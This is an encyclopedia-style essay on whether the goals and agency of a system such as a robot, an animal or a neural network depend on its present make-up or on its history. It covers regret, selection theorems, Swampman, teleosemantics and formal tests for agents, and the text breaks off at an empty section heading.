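# Abstract properties of goal-directed agents that hold independently of how they were built

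## What does it mean to describe agents without saying how they were built?

An agent is a system whose actions an observer can understand as aimed at particular outcomes. People are agents, and on most accounts so are wolves, companies and chess programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agency in a very broad sense is virtually everywhere, since anything that brings about a change acts on something else, but philosophers usually reserve the term for the performance of intentional actions. Theories of agency mostly use a sense between these two, which excludes landslides but can include a chess program whether or not it intends anything.

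Some of these theories claim that anything that pursues goals well must have certain other properties, whether people designed it, natural selection produced it, a training procedure tuned it or it formed by chance. Stating these claims exactly requires a few terms, most of them from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies systems that act and receive rewards.

### A robot and a broken machine

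In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a maintenance robot faced with a broken machine. The robot can attempt the repair, or it can look for an engineer and report the fault. Its environment is the world it acts on, defined formally by a set of possible states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. A goal specifies which states to reach, sometimes in a particular order or within a time limit. This robot's goal is that either the machine works again or an engineer knows about the fault. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed so far. A computer program, an electrical circuit and a clerk with a rulebook could all carry out the same policy.

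Suppose the repair succeeds half the time, the search for an engineer succeeds 80% of the time, and the robot has time for only one of them. The best policy is always to search. A robot that always attempts the repair succeeds with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8, and regret is that shortfall. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, measures it as a fraction of the best achievable result, which gives 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375. A robot that searches nine times in ten has a regret of just under 0.04.

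Regret depends on how often the robot takes the worse option and how much worse that option is. If the repair worked 79% of the time, a robot that always attempted it would have a regret of only about 0.01, so we could not infer from its low regret that it can tell the two options apart.

Success in this example is all or nothing, but a utility function allows for degrees. It assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers options with higher expected numbers. If a repaired machine has the value 1, an informed engineer 0.5 and failure 0, then attempting the repair has an expected value of 0.5 and searching only 0.4. Attempting the repair becomes the best policy, and the robot that always does so has no regret. How well a system performs therefore depends on which goal it is scored against, and it is debatable whether that goal is a fact about the robot or about the people who wanted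 their machine repaired.

### Three identical machines

Three of these robots could be identical now, down to the last connection, but have different origins. Engineers designed one of them part by part. An automatic training procedure produced another by repeatedly adjusting its inner workings until it dealt well with broken machines. The third formed by accident when a storm in a scrapyard threw the right parts into the right places, which is extremely unlikely but physically possible.

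Behaviour is what a system does, or would do, in every situation it could meet. Structure is how its parts produce that behaviour, for example by using a model of the world to search over plans. History is the process of design, evolution or training that produced the system. The engineered, trained and accidental robots have the same structure, and therefore the same behaviour, but different histories, so we cannot infer a system's history from its present structure. We also cannot infer structure from behaviour, because a robot that looked up every response in one enormous table could match all three robots in every situation without containing a plan or a model.

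A description is history-free if it fits either all three robots or none of them. Descriptions of their weight, their policy and their regret on a stated goal clearly fit all three. Other descriptions are disputed, such as whether the accidental robot malfunctions when it drops a wrench. Historical theories of function tie what a part is for to what it was designed or selected to do. On these theories the accidental robot has not malfunctioned, because none of its parts is for anything.

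### The form of the claims

Some claims about agents don't mention how the agents were built. These claims share a logical form: for every system in class C that meets condition P, property Q holds.

A reader's review of Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) presents a result from computer science as a model. Here C is the class of algorithms that sort a list by comparing items two at a time, and P is the property of sorting every list correctly. A list of n items can start in n! different orders, and each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. The conclusion, Q, is that any such algorithm needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons on some lists, which means 22 for ten items. The bound holds whether a programmer wrote the algorithm or an evolutionary search found it. It does not hold for methods outside C, such as sorting numbers into bins by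 their digits, and much of the work in any such theorem is defining the class.

Richens and colleagues prove a theorem of this form about agents. C contains policies that take a goal as input and act in a finite, fully observed environment. P is a bound on how far the policy falls short of the best possible success rate, for every goal up to a certain complexity. Q is that one can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from the policy alone. They claim this for any such agent "regardless of the details of its training and architecture".

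A theorem that any agent meeting condition P has property Q can be valid but unhelpful, because nothing could meet P, because nothing real does, or because Q is trivial.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, give an example of a condition that no agent can meet. They call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if its performance converges to the best possible in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. They prove that no policy does this under any computable way of discounting future rewards. For example, suppose a world has two buttons, where "up" always earns ½ and "down" earns nothing. A strongly optimal policy must eventually give up long runs of "down", because they forgo too much reward. Suppose a second world is identical up to that point, but afterwards a long enough unbroken run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for each further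 press. The policy receives the same rewards in both worlds, so it acts the same in both and never finds the higher reward. Since no agent meets the condition, any theorem about every strongly asymptotically optimal agent is true regardless of what it concludes.

But the set was empty because Lattimore and Hutter restricted C to deterministic policies. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs a randomising policy that meets the strong condition, provided the agent does not grow ever more farsighted. A randomising agent can keep exploring infinitely often while its probability of exploring shrinks towards zero, for example by exploring with probability 1/t at step t.

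No computer can run that policy in full generality, because it weighs each possible environment by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and that length can't be computed in general. Lattimore and Hutter find that no computable deterministic policy meets even a weaker condition, which requires only optimal play on average in the long run. For any such policy, one can write an environment that rewards whichever action the policy does not take. Results about uncomputable agents may describe a limit that real systems approach, but that claim needs a separate argument.

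A condition can also fail to cover real systems for more ordinary reasons. Richens and colleagues avoid the classical axioms of rational choice because, they argue, current agents violate them. *Position* (2025) objects to treating agents built on language models as normal agents. It argues that even with external memory and tools, they remain stateless, random and sensitive to wording, so it is unclear what the one persisting agent is. This is less of a problem for conditions about performance, because one can measure a system's regret on a task without first settling whether it is one agent or several.

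Triviality is harder to spot because a trivial theorem may sound impressive. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI, his idealised universal agent, has this property. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proved that every policy has it in the very broad class of environments for which AIXI was designed, even a policy that always takes the same action. Wherever a rival first acts differently from a given policy, some environment rewards the given policy's choice from then on, so the rival does worse in that environment.

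A condition that is too broad causes a similar problem. A definition that equates goal-directedness with optimal behaviour counts a stone as goal-directed, because a stone cannot move and so nothing it could do would serve a goal better than what it already does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises this objection to behavioural definitions, but allows that excluding goals the system cannot affect may rule out the stone.

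### Definitions, necessity and selection

The stone is a problem for a definition of "agent". Such a definition sets which systems are under discussion. It can't be proved the way a theorem can, but it can fail by being too wide or too narrow for its purpose.

A necessity theorem proves that every system meeting a stated condition has some further property, however the system was built. Such theorems are easy to confuse with proofs that a property is sufficient. Nayebi points out that classical control theory shows how to build an optimal controller around a belief state, which is a running estimate of the parts of the world the controller cannot see. This proves that a good controller can use a belief state, but a necessity theorem would have to prove that every good controller must. Nayebi also notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its tasks never test.

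Selection theorems concern which kinds of agent survive when some process filters many candidates by performance. Many start from a proof of dominance, meaning that for any strategy without property Q, another strategy does better. Wentworth's follow-up post, *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, lists the further premises needed for a prediction: the space of strategies must be rich enough, the selection process must be able to find the better ones, and the theorem's assumptions must fit that process. These premises depend on some of the agent's history, including the criterion of selection, but not on whether evolution, a market or a training run applied that criterion. The term is used loosely. Nayebi calls his results selection theorems, although they prove that low regret requires certain internal structure, which makes them necessity theorems in the sense above.

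### The hope for a theory like computability

Agent foundations is a research programme that looks for results of this kind. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair, one of its researchers, describes the aim as a mathematical formulation of what it means to be an agent that people could use to work out how agents may act and how to build them safely. One practical reason to leave out how agents were built is that nobody knows which designs or training methods will produce the most capable systems, and a theorem that assumes nothing about either would still hold if both changed. The programme is small and unsettled. Dovetail, the group Altair helps lead, won a grant from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency in 2025, but Altair writes in *About this wiki* that there are very few statements about the field that most of its researchers would accept without modification.

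Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, bases his case for studying agents through theory rather than experiment on a comparison with the theory of computation. Computation does not depend on what carries it out. Once mathematicians had the right definition, they could prove what machines can and cannot compute without examining any machine, and Turing did so in 1936, before general-purpose electronic computers existed. Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's day could have done the same with no knowledge of transistors, and adds that much of the theory of quantum computing came before working quantum computers. He thinks Archimedes probably could not have done it, because nothing in his experience would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. Altair holds that researchers already have comparable experience of agents but lack an understanding of it. His second reason for not running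 experiments is that existing AI models do not display the phenomenon he studies. This reason is weaker, because it will no longer apply once models do display it.

The main objection came from an anonymous commenter under Altair's post, who argued that computation may be an exception, an intuitive idea that happened to have a tidy formal core and that people remember because it worked. Many other intuitive ideas have never been successfully formalized, so grouping agency with computation assumes what needs to be shown. On this view, experiments are needed to find out whether a piece of mathematics describes anything. Another commenter, Mateusz Bagiński, suggested that the study of agency might turn out more like the study of complex systems, where one can prove some neat results but has to simulate or observe much of the behaviour. *We are confused about agency*, written from inside the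 field, likens agency to biological life, which has common principles and hard limits but many separate mechanisms.

Altair replied that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current systems, and that after more than three years of work he did not yet have one to test. Readers also pointed out that Turing was trying to settle a question in pure mathematics, Hilbert's problem of whether a mechanical procedure could decide every statement of logic, and had no plan to build better computers. His work still shows that good theory can come before the machines, but it is a weaker precedent for a programme with a practical goal. People accepted Turing's definition of computation as the right one largely because other definitions, developed independently, proved equivalent to it. Definitions of agency have not converged in this way so far, which is a better reason for doubt than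 the lack of experiments.

### Two approaches to a trained system

Those who hope for a history-free theory of agents take what can be called the ontological approach. They try to say what an agent is, and what follows from being one, from its present make-up and dispositions alone. The historical approach instead uses the process that produced the system, either to settle what its goals are or to predict what it will do. The two approaches can be used together. In *Our research agenda*, Dovetail bets that one can judge the safety of an AI system largely from general properties of its architecture, such as how strong an optimiser it is. In the same passage, it treats the effect of different training processes on the odds of getting a safe system as an open question.

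The choice between them hardly matters in practice for the engineered robot, since its designers can consult the blueprint. It matters a great deal for trained artefacts such as neural networks, whose workings come from an optimisation process rather than a designer. Suppose two trained robots have each mended every machine in the workshop, but one pursues working machines and the other pursues the green light that comes on when a machine works. They will behave differently the first time a light fails, and no test in which all the lights work could have distinguished them. If we could read their structure, we could predict this without knowing their histories. Otherwise, we would want to know whether any lights had failed during training.

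## Is having a goal a matter of present make-up or of past history?

The robot that pursues working machines and the robot that pursues green lights seem to have different goals, and we seem able to tell this from their present make-up alone. But many philosophers hold that a system has purposes, or thoughts about anything, only because of how it came to exist. Some formal definitions of an agent also mention the process that created it, but the philosophical dispute began with the parts of living things.

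### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Biologists count the pumping as its function and the noise as a by-product, although the heart does both equally reliably. Selected-effects theories of function, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander did much to develop, explain the difference by history. The basic idea, as Papineau (2022) puts it in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, is that a trait T has the function F if the past selection of T depended on its causing F. Ancestral hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping, and the noise made no difference. A heart that has stopped pumping has the same ancestry, so pumping is still its function and we can say it is malfunctioning.

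Robert Cummins proposed the main rival account in 1975. On his view, a part's function is what it now contributes to some capacity of the whole system. The heart's function is to pump because pumping helps explain how the body circulates oxygen. Function doesn't depend on ancestry, so a heart that formed by chance would have the same function as any other.

This account has difficulty explaining malfunction. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) takes up Neander's objection that a part shouldn't need to be able to perform a function in order to have it. If it did, a heart that could no longer pump would no longer have the function of pumping, so it would not be failing at that function but just playing a different causal role.

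One account explains why a part exists and the other explains how the whole works, and a biologist can use both. They conflict only over which one sets a standard that a part can fail to meet.

However, persisting because of its effects is not enough to give something a function. In Christopher Boorse's example, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Nicholas Shea responded in a 2018 book by listing the kinds of history that count, chiefly natural selection and learning from feedback. Both build up complex systems that bring about results reliably in varied conditions. Because learning counts, the parts of a trained artefact such as a neural network can have functions even though the artefact never evolved.

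### Why Dretske required learning

Hearts have functions but are not agents, so having a goal must take something more. Fred Dretske held that behaviour is action only when thought controls it, and that this requires learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the theory as three conditions:

1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment.
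2. The system learns to produce behaviour B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets has a visual system that enters a certain state when one is in view. The bird pecks at things as it explores, finds that the red pellets taste good, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. The state now causes the pecking because it indicated red pellets during learning. For Dretske, this makes the state something like a belief that a red pellet is there, and makes the pecking an action.

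A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and switches on the heating, but an engineer made the connection. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some internal state that correlates with the season, but evolution connected that state to the colour change. Dretske counted neither as an agent. Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that it is unclear why learning must establish such a connection when evolution or design could do it as well.

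One reason to require learning is that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents. Butlin finds this unsatisfying, and it does little more than repeat the disputed claim that they aren't agents. A better reason is that agents need some independence from the information that went into their initial form. Butlin says that a full defence would need more than this, but grants Dretske the point in order to discuss something else.

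*The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz, 2016) offers a separate argument that agents must learn. An agent must control its actions, which requires that the mechanism behind them belong to the agent, and a mechanism comes to belong to an agent through learning. Räz's example is a simple program that has to block an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the program has to learn from rewards what the arrows mean. As it learns, its designers hand over control to it.

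This is a reason to deny that the engineered robot controls its actions, because its designers settled what it would do. It is a weaker reason for the scrapyard robot, because nobody designed that robot and so its mechanism belongs to nobody else.

### Two neural networks

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, because AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets them. In training, the network receives a picture, assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories and receives the correct label. An algorithm then adjusts the network's connections to make that label more probable. Eventually some internal pattern correlates with pictures of pandas, and the network outputs "panda" when the pattern occurs, having learned to do so because of the correlation. But AlexNet only sorts pictures and doesn't seem to pursue anything.

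Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a system that reached human-level performance on Atari video games in 2015. DQN receives the pixels on the screen and the score, and its outputs are the moves a human player could make. Nobody tells it the correct move. Instead it learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future score it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each move it corrects its estimate in the direction of

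R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the score it has just received, γ is a discount on later points, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation.

Suppose in a simple game the player can take a coin, which scores 1 point and ends the game, or a key, which scores nothing but opens the way to a treasure worth 10. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the system moves each estimate by half the correction. The first time it takes the key and then the treasure, its estimate for the key stays at zero, but its estimate for the treasure rises to 5. The second time, the correction for the key is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the key's estimate rises to 2.25. This is already more than the coin's 1 point, and with practice it will approach 9.

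DQN therefore learns to take the key because of what the key makes possible later. AlexNet could not learn anything like this, because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training method would not account for such an effect even if there were one.

Butlin concludes that an agent is a system that has learned to produce outputs for their instrumental value, meaning their contribution to good results over a series of interactions. The learning process must use information about how outputs change later inputs. On this view, DQN gradually becomes an agent as it trains, and remains one if engineers then stop it from learning. A program that plans perfectly with a model its programmer supplied is not an agent, because it has learned nothing.

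History matters even when behaviour is the same. Suppose we record what a trained DQN does in every situation, then use AlexNet's method to train a second network to give the same outputs. The two networks play identically, but Butlin counts only DQN as an agent. The copy takes the key because taking it was the correct answer in its training data, and its training did not depend on what taking the key leads to.

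Butlin considers explaining a system's actions by what happens inside it when it acts, but objects that this would not distinguish AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. This objection seems to me the weakest step in the argument.

 

When DQN acts, it estimates its future score, and its moves change what it sees next. These are facts about the present, and neither is true of AlexNet. An account that ignores history could therefore also classify DQN as an agent and AlexNet as not one, although it might have to accept the copy as an agent too.

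Butlin's account of goals can also miss a difference between the robots with the green lights. He ties a system's goal to the feedback that its learning promotes, and says that he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. If the same training procedure, with the same rewards, produced both robots, they have the same goal in his sense, even though they will act differently when a light fails.

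### Swampman

The best-known objection to historical theories comes from a case that Donald Davidson described in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical copy of Davidson, called Swampman. Swampman walks and talks just as Davidson would, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If thoughts require a history of selection or learning, then Swampman isn't thinking about the swamp even when he complains about its smell.

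The Swampman objection applies to goals as well as thoughts, because a goal is always about something. It most threatens teleosemantics, which explains what mental states are about in terms of biological functions. For example, a frog's tongue shoots out when its eye sends a certain signal. The function of the tongue-snapping system is to catch insects, which it can do only if an insect is there, so on this theory the signal represents an insect. If functions depend on past selection, then what mental states are about also depends on past selection.

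Some philosophers accept the result. Butlin agrees that Swampman would not immediately be an agent, which leaves open the possibility that he becomes one as he learns. *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* notes that many philosophers also deny that a swamp creature's heart has the function of pumping blood, but describes this view as hard to accept.

Papineau argues that the result is less strange than it looks, and compares thought with water. People first identified water by surface properties, such as being colourless and tasteless, and chemists later discovered that it is H₂O. An imaginary liquid with the same surface properties but a different composition would be fake water, and would not refute the claim that water is H₂O. Papineau holds that we similarly identify representation by how creatures behave, and that scientists have found that creatures that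 represent share an underlying history of selection. Swampman has no such history, so on this view he would be a fake, like the imaginary liquid.

Peter Schulte objected that the two cases are different. Being H₂O explains why water behaves as it does. But Swampman behaves exactly like Davidson without any history of selection, so something in their present make-up, rather than such a history, must explain the behaviour.

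Papineau replies that the nature of a kind has to explain why certain features occur together across all its members, which is a different task from explaining how each member works. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have acute senses, large mouths or beaks and the ability to swoop. They share these features because natural selection shaped each of them separately for catching insects in flight, not because they have the same internal composition or a common ancestor that hunted in the air. Systems that represent the world also share features, such as recognising the same thing under varied conditions and adjusting their responses through learning, and they too have evolved many times. Papineau concludes that selection unites them.

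Papineau acknowledges that this defence depends on Swampman being imaginary. If swamp creatures were common, scientists could not have found that everything that represents has a history of selection. But trained neural networks are real, and some recognise objects under varied conditions and learn from feedback without having evolved. Papineau could count training as a kind of selection, since he already allows that selection among connections in a developing brain may create functions. But this would not cover a machine that engineers designed part by part. He also concedes that studying representation without any commitment to history can be productive, which is most of what the ontological approach requires.

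### Dropping the historical condition

The remaining reply to Swampman keeps the link between meaning and purpose but drops the requirement that purpose come from a history. Demski, in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, distinguishes two senses in which something can be optimised. A thing is historically optimised if some process, such as evolution or design, optimised it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by assuming that it serves some purpose, whatever its origin. Davidson is optimised in both senses. Swampman lacks the history but is still structurally optimised, because we can predict a great deal about him by assuming that his body and thoughts serve the usual biological purposes.

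Demski holds that a thing means what it has been optimised to reflect, so whether Swampman's thoughts mean anything depends on which of the two senses we choose. The structural sense makes his thoughts meaningful, but it has the drawback of making accidental inscriptions meaningful too. For example, atoms of gas pass through so many arrangements that somewhere in the universe some of them will briefly spell out "1+1=2".

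Demski argues that the gas counts, even though anyone who expected gases to spell out truths would nearly always be wrong, because we have to be able to judge things individually and the hypothesis of a purpose fits this patch of gas very well at this moment. Demski is unsure about this argument and sees drawbacks either way. The alternative to counting the gas is to adopt the historical sense, which excludes the gas but also excludes Swampman's first thoughts, at least until his brain has had time to improve them.

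James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, suggests including Swampman but excluding the gas by requiring that a state has content only if one mechanism produces it and another uses it to guide behaviour. Swampman's eyes and muscles are related in this way, and the gas has nothing similar. The scrapyard robot would qualify too. Diacoumis admits that it is unclear which mechanism counts as the user, since several may respond to the same state and there is no history to single one out.

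Hundertmark raises a more general dilemma for ahistorical teleosemantics. His main targets are Timothy Schroeder, for whom a function comes from a system that regulates something towards a goal state, and Bence Nanay, for whom a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. He argues that both rely on dispositions, meaning what something would do under certain conditions, which raises the question of what those conditions are.

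If the relevant conditions are the actual ones, content is too easy to lose. On Schroeder's theory, a visual representation has content only if some system would correct it if it didn't match the world. No such correction would happen in a pitch-dark room, so the representation would have no content. Yet people can have visual hallucinations in the dark. On Nanay's theory, an animal in a breeding programme where nothing it does could affect its fitness would be unable to act.

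Schroeder and Nanay could instead appeal to standard conditions. A sugar cube in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve in water under standard conditions, which don't include cling film. For an eye or a brain, though, standard conditions seem to be those in which the rest of the body works as designed and the environment is suitable. Hundertmark argues that design in a living thing is a matter of past selection, so these standard conditions would depend on history too. He allows that someone might define them without history, but says that anyone who takes this approach still has to supply the definition.

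Theorems about agents avoid this dilemma because their conditions are explicit. A proof about regret applies to specified environments and goals, whether or not those environments are normal for the agent. But it doesn't establish which goal, if any, is the agent's own.

### What language models represent

Philosophers now apply these theories to large language models, which learn from text by predicting the next word. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein argued that training is a form of artificial selection, with the important difference that training, unlike random mutation, adjusts a network's connections in the direction that reduces its errors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that a theory based on evolution alone cannot easily account for such models, and recommends Shea's looser version.

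In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first posted in 2023, published in 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière make the fullest case for using selection history. They ask whether a language model trained only on text can have internal states that are about dogs or rainstorms. They argue that for a state to be about something, it must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of human speakers and writers, and training must have favoured the state because it carried that information.

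They think models most clearly meet the second condition in fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model helpful and accurate. An answer's accuracy depends on how the world is, so fine-tuning preserves states that carry information about the world. They argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough in narrow domains. Models that learn only to predict legal moves in a board game develop states that encode the positions of the pieces, and those states affect the models' predictions. On this view, adding a camera or a robot body makes no difference unless training selects states for the information they carry.

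Two papers from 2026 accept the historical test and argue that language models do badly on it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that after the first stage of training, a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing what people believe. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that the theory gained its credibility from cases of animals without language, which natural selection shaped for feeding and fleeing. Language models, the paper argues, are instead selected for producing adequate language, and their connection to the world derives from the people who rate their answers.

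The disagreement is partly about how far a selection history can determine what a state represents. If the raters are always right, training equally rewards a state that tracks the truth and one that tracks the raters' beliefs. The same problem arises for frogs and toads. Goldstein and Levinstein take a toad's hunting signal to represent small, dark, moving objects, while Papineau takes the frog's to represent a flying insect. An ancestor that caught insects by snapping at small dark objects would have had the same record of success on either reading. The objection about raters is weaker where training checks an answer by running a program or moving an object, because no rater's belief then decides what counts as success.

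Williams (2026), in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, rejects training history as the test of a system's function. He proposes deployment functions, which come from what people design, deploy or use a system to do. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next word. The function of a part inside the chatbot is then whatever that part does that contributes to those answers.

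A part can have a deployment function even if the engineers don't know about the part. Roman concrete lasts in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures, and Williams holds that forming them was the minerals' function, although no Roman could have known it. Unlike a Cummins function, a deployment function sets a standard, so a part that stops contributing is malfunctioning. Williams also argues that the concept suits researchers who study the insides of models, since they mostly want to explain how well a model does what people use it for now.

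That is a good reason to use deployment functions to study reliability, but we can learn little from them about what a system itself pursues. If a model works towards something that none of its users want, its deployment function shows only that it is failing at its job. Deployment functions also depend on people's intentions, which, like the system's training, are not part of its present make-up.

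Butlin's test is different because it concerns agency. On his view, a model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent, because its predictions in training never affected its next input. Fine-tuning that rewards whole answers could change this, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for its next word.

### The same three machines

Of the engineered, trained and accidental robots from the workshop, only the trained one can have a goal on Butlin's account, and only if its training depended on the consequences of its actions. The engineered robot is like his example of a robot programmed to move efficiently through a maze, which does things for their later effects but hasn't learned to. Anyone who holds this view must accept that three robots that will behave identically from now on differ in whether they have a goal. If the workshop lost its records and mixed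 the robots up, no examination could show which of them had the goal.

This isn't absurd, since a perfect forgery of a banknote also differs from a real one only in its history, and the difference matters to a bank. But it has an odd consequence if the robots keep learning. Given the same experiences, they would stay identical, yet the accidental robot would gradually acquire a goal that the trained one already had, even though the two never differed in behavior or make-up.

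Those who take the ontological approach must reach the same verdict on all three robots. If the engineered robot malfunctions when it drops a wrench, so does the accidental one, even though no designer or selection process favoured a firm grip. They must therefore explain what makes the drop a failure. They might say that it makes the robot less likely to reach an outcome that the rest of its structure steers towards, but then they must say under what conditions the steering counts, without relying on what the robot was built for.

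If having a goal depends only on present make-up, a robot assembled by accident can have a goal by luck, even though it has no training records. When a robot does have training records, they are only evidence of what it pursues.

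## Can an agent be recognised without knowing where it came from?

Suppose the workshop acquires a fourth robot, and nobody knows who or what made it. To find out whether it is an agent, we could watch what it does, open it up and trace its internal states, or change how the workshop works and see whether the robot changes its policy. Researchers have based formal definitions of an agent on each kind of evidence, and the same machine can count as an agent under one definition but not another.

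### Watching what it does

Most of the formal definitions start from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. We take this stance towards a system when we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will act rationally given them. The alternative is the physical stance, in which we predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Dennett holds that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

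In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this idea into a calculation. They give the example of a falling stone, whose whole path can be predicted from Newton's laws. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola. The reverse is true of the neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it starts heating when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "it tries to keep the room at the set temperature".

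The calculation compares two hypotheses, which start out equally probable. If the system is a device, some rule maps its inputs directly to its outputs. If it is an agent, it has a goal and usually takes the best available action for that goal, with occasional mistakes. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)],

where each term on the right averages over many possible goals or many possible rules. This amounts to a test of compression. If a hypothesis gives a record of behaviour the probability p, we can use the hypothesis to write the record down in about log₂(1/p) bits, so the better hypothesis is the one that shortens the record more.

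Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four balloons. Device rules could respond only to the triangle's last move and the square in front of it. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times as probable under the device hypothesis. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, because the device rules explained its path even worse.

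Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The observer classified it as an agent if the agent hypothesis allowed the goal to change, and otherwise as a device. The classification therefore depends on which explanations the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the result as a subjective probability. The observer needs to know the grid and the candidate goals, but not where the triangle came from.

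The verdict also depends on how broad the set of device rules is. If it includes every possible computer program, some of those programs contain a planner, so a device description can reproduce any agent's behaviour with a fixed extra penalty for describing the planner. The agent hypothesis can then never score better by more than that penalty, however long the observer watches. One remedy is to also penalise programs that take a long time to run.

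### Reading beliefs from internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether describing a machine as having beliefs and goals is consistent with its internal workings, rather than whether the description improves an observer's predictions. Applying their definition requires knowing the machine's internal states, how each input changes the state, and which output each state produces.

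We then look for an interpretation map, which pairs every internal state with beliefs about some hidden world. The beliefs are probabilities, and they come with a model of how that world responds to the machine's outputs and generates its inputs. The map must satisfy two conditions:

1. Whenever an input moves the machine into a new state, the beliefs paired with that state are the ones that Bayes' rule yields from the old beliefs, the last action and the input.
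2. For some reward function, the machine's output in every state is the best action given its beliefs.

A decision problem of this kind, in which the decision-maker can't see the full state of the world, is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Biehl and Virgo propose the term "agent" for a machine together with such an interpretation.

One example is based on a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, and its inputs are 1 or 2. It outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. We interpret m as the probability the machine assigns to the hidden world being in condition A rather than B.

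Suppose m is 0.5, so the machine outputs 2. According to the model, the world will then be in condition A with probability 0.45, and the next input will be 1 with probability 0.9 in condition A and 0.4 in condition B. If the input is 1, Bayes' rule gives condition A a probability of

(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648.

The machine contains no explicit probabilities, only the formula 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60) for updating m after this input. When m is 0.5, the formula also gives 0.648. If the input had been 2, m would have fallen to 0.12, and a second 2 would have lowered it to about 0.105. This is below the threshold, so the machine would have switched to output 1, as the best policy for Sondik's problem requires.

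We can check this without knowing anything about the machine's surroundings. The hidden world doesn't have to exist, and the machine never receives the rewards. A machine with a mistaken model of its environment may do badly, but its beliefs and actions can still be consistent. We don't need to know the machine's origin either, so the same interpretations would apply to Swampman as to the man he duplicates.

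The definition is too strict for real agents, which update their beliefs only approximately and often act suboptimally. Biehl and Virgo offer it as one example of a precise definition and do not claim that all agents fit it. The definition is also too lenient, because any deterministic machine can satisfy it. We can let the hidden world be a copy of the machine's internal states, and set the reward to 1 for the output the machine gives in each state and 0 for any other. The machine then has accurate beliefs and acts optimally, but this description only restates its behaviour.

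McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a similar result about behaviour. Every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and environment, because one can always construct an environment in which the first departure from the policy makes success impossible. For example, a rock that never moves counts as perfectly rational if we attribute to it the belief that any movement would make success impossible.

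They describe this as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to identify agents by special features of their behaviour. It holds even if the observer knows what the system would do after every possible sequence of inputs. We can exclude the rock only by restricting which goals and beliefs count. We could require them to be simple, as in the compression test, or require the beliefs to fit the actual environment. Someone who takes the historical approach could require the goal to be one the system was selected for, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer this restriction to the others.

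McGregor and colleagues also show that the right way to update beliefs can depend on the goal. Suppose an agent only needs to succeed once. After its first move, there is a 90% chance that it has succeeded and is in room X, and a 10% chance that it has failed and is in room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart, and success requires a different action in each. An ordinary Bayesian observer would assign room X a 90% probability, but the agent should act as if it were in room Y, because in room X it has nothing left to achieve. If we infer its beliefs from its actions, it will seem certain that it has failed.

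### Changing what its actions do

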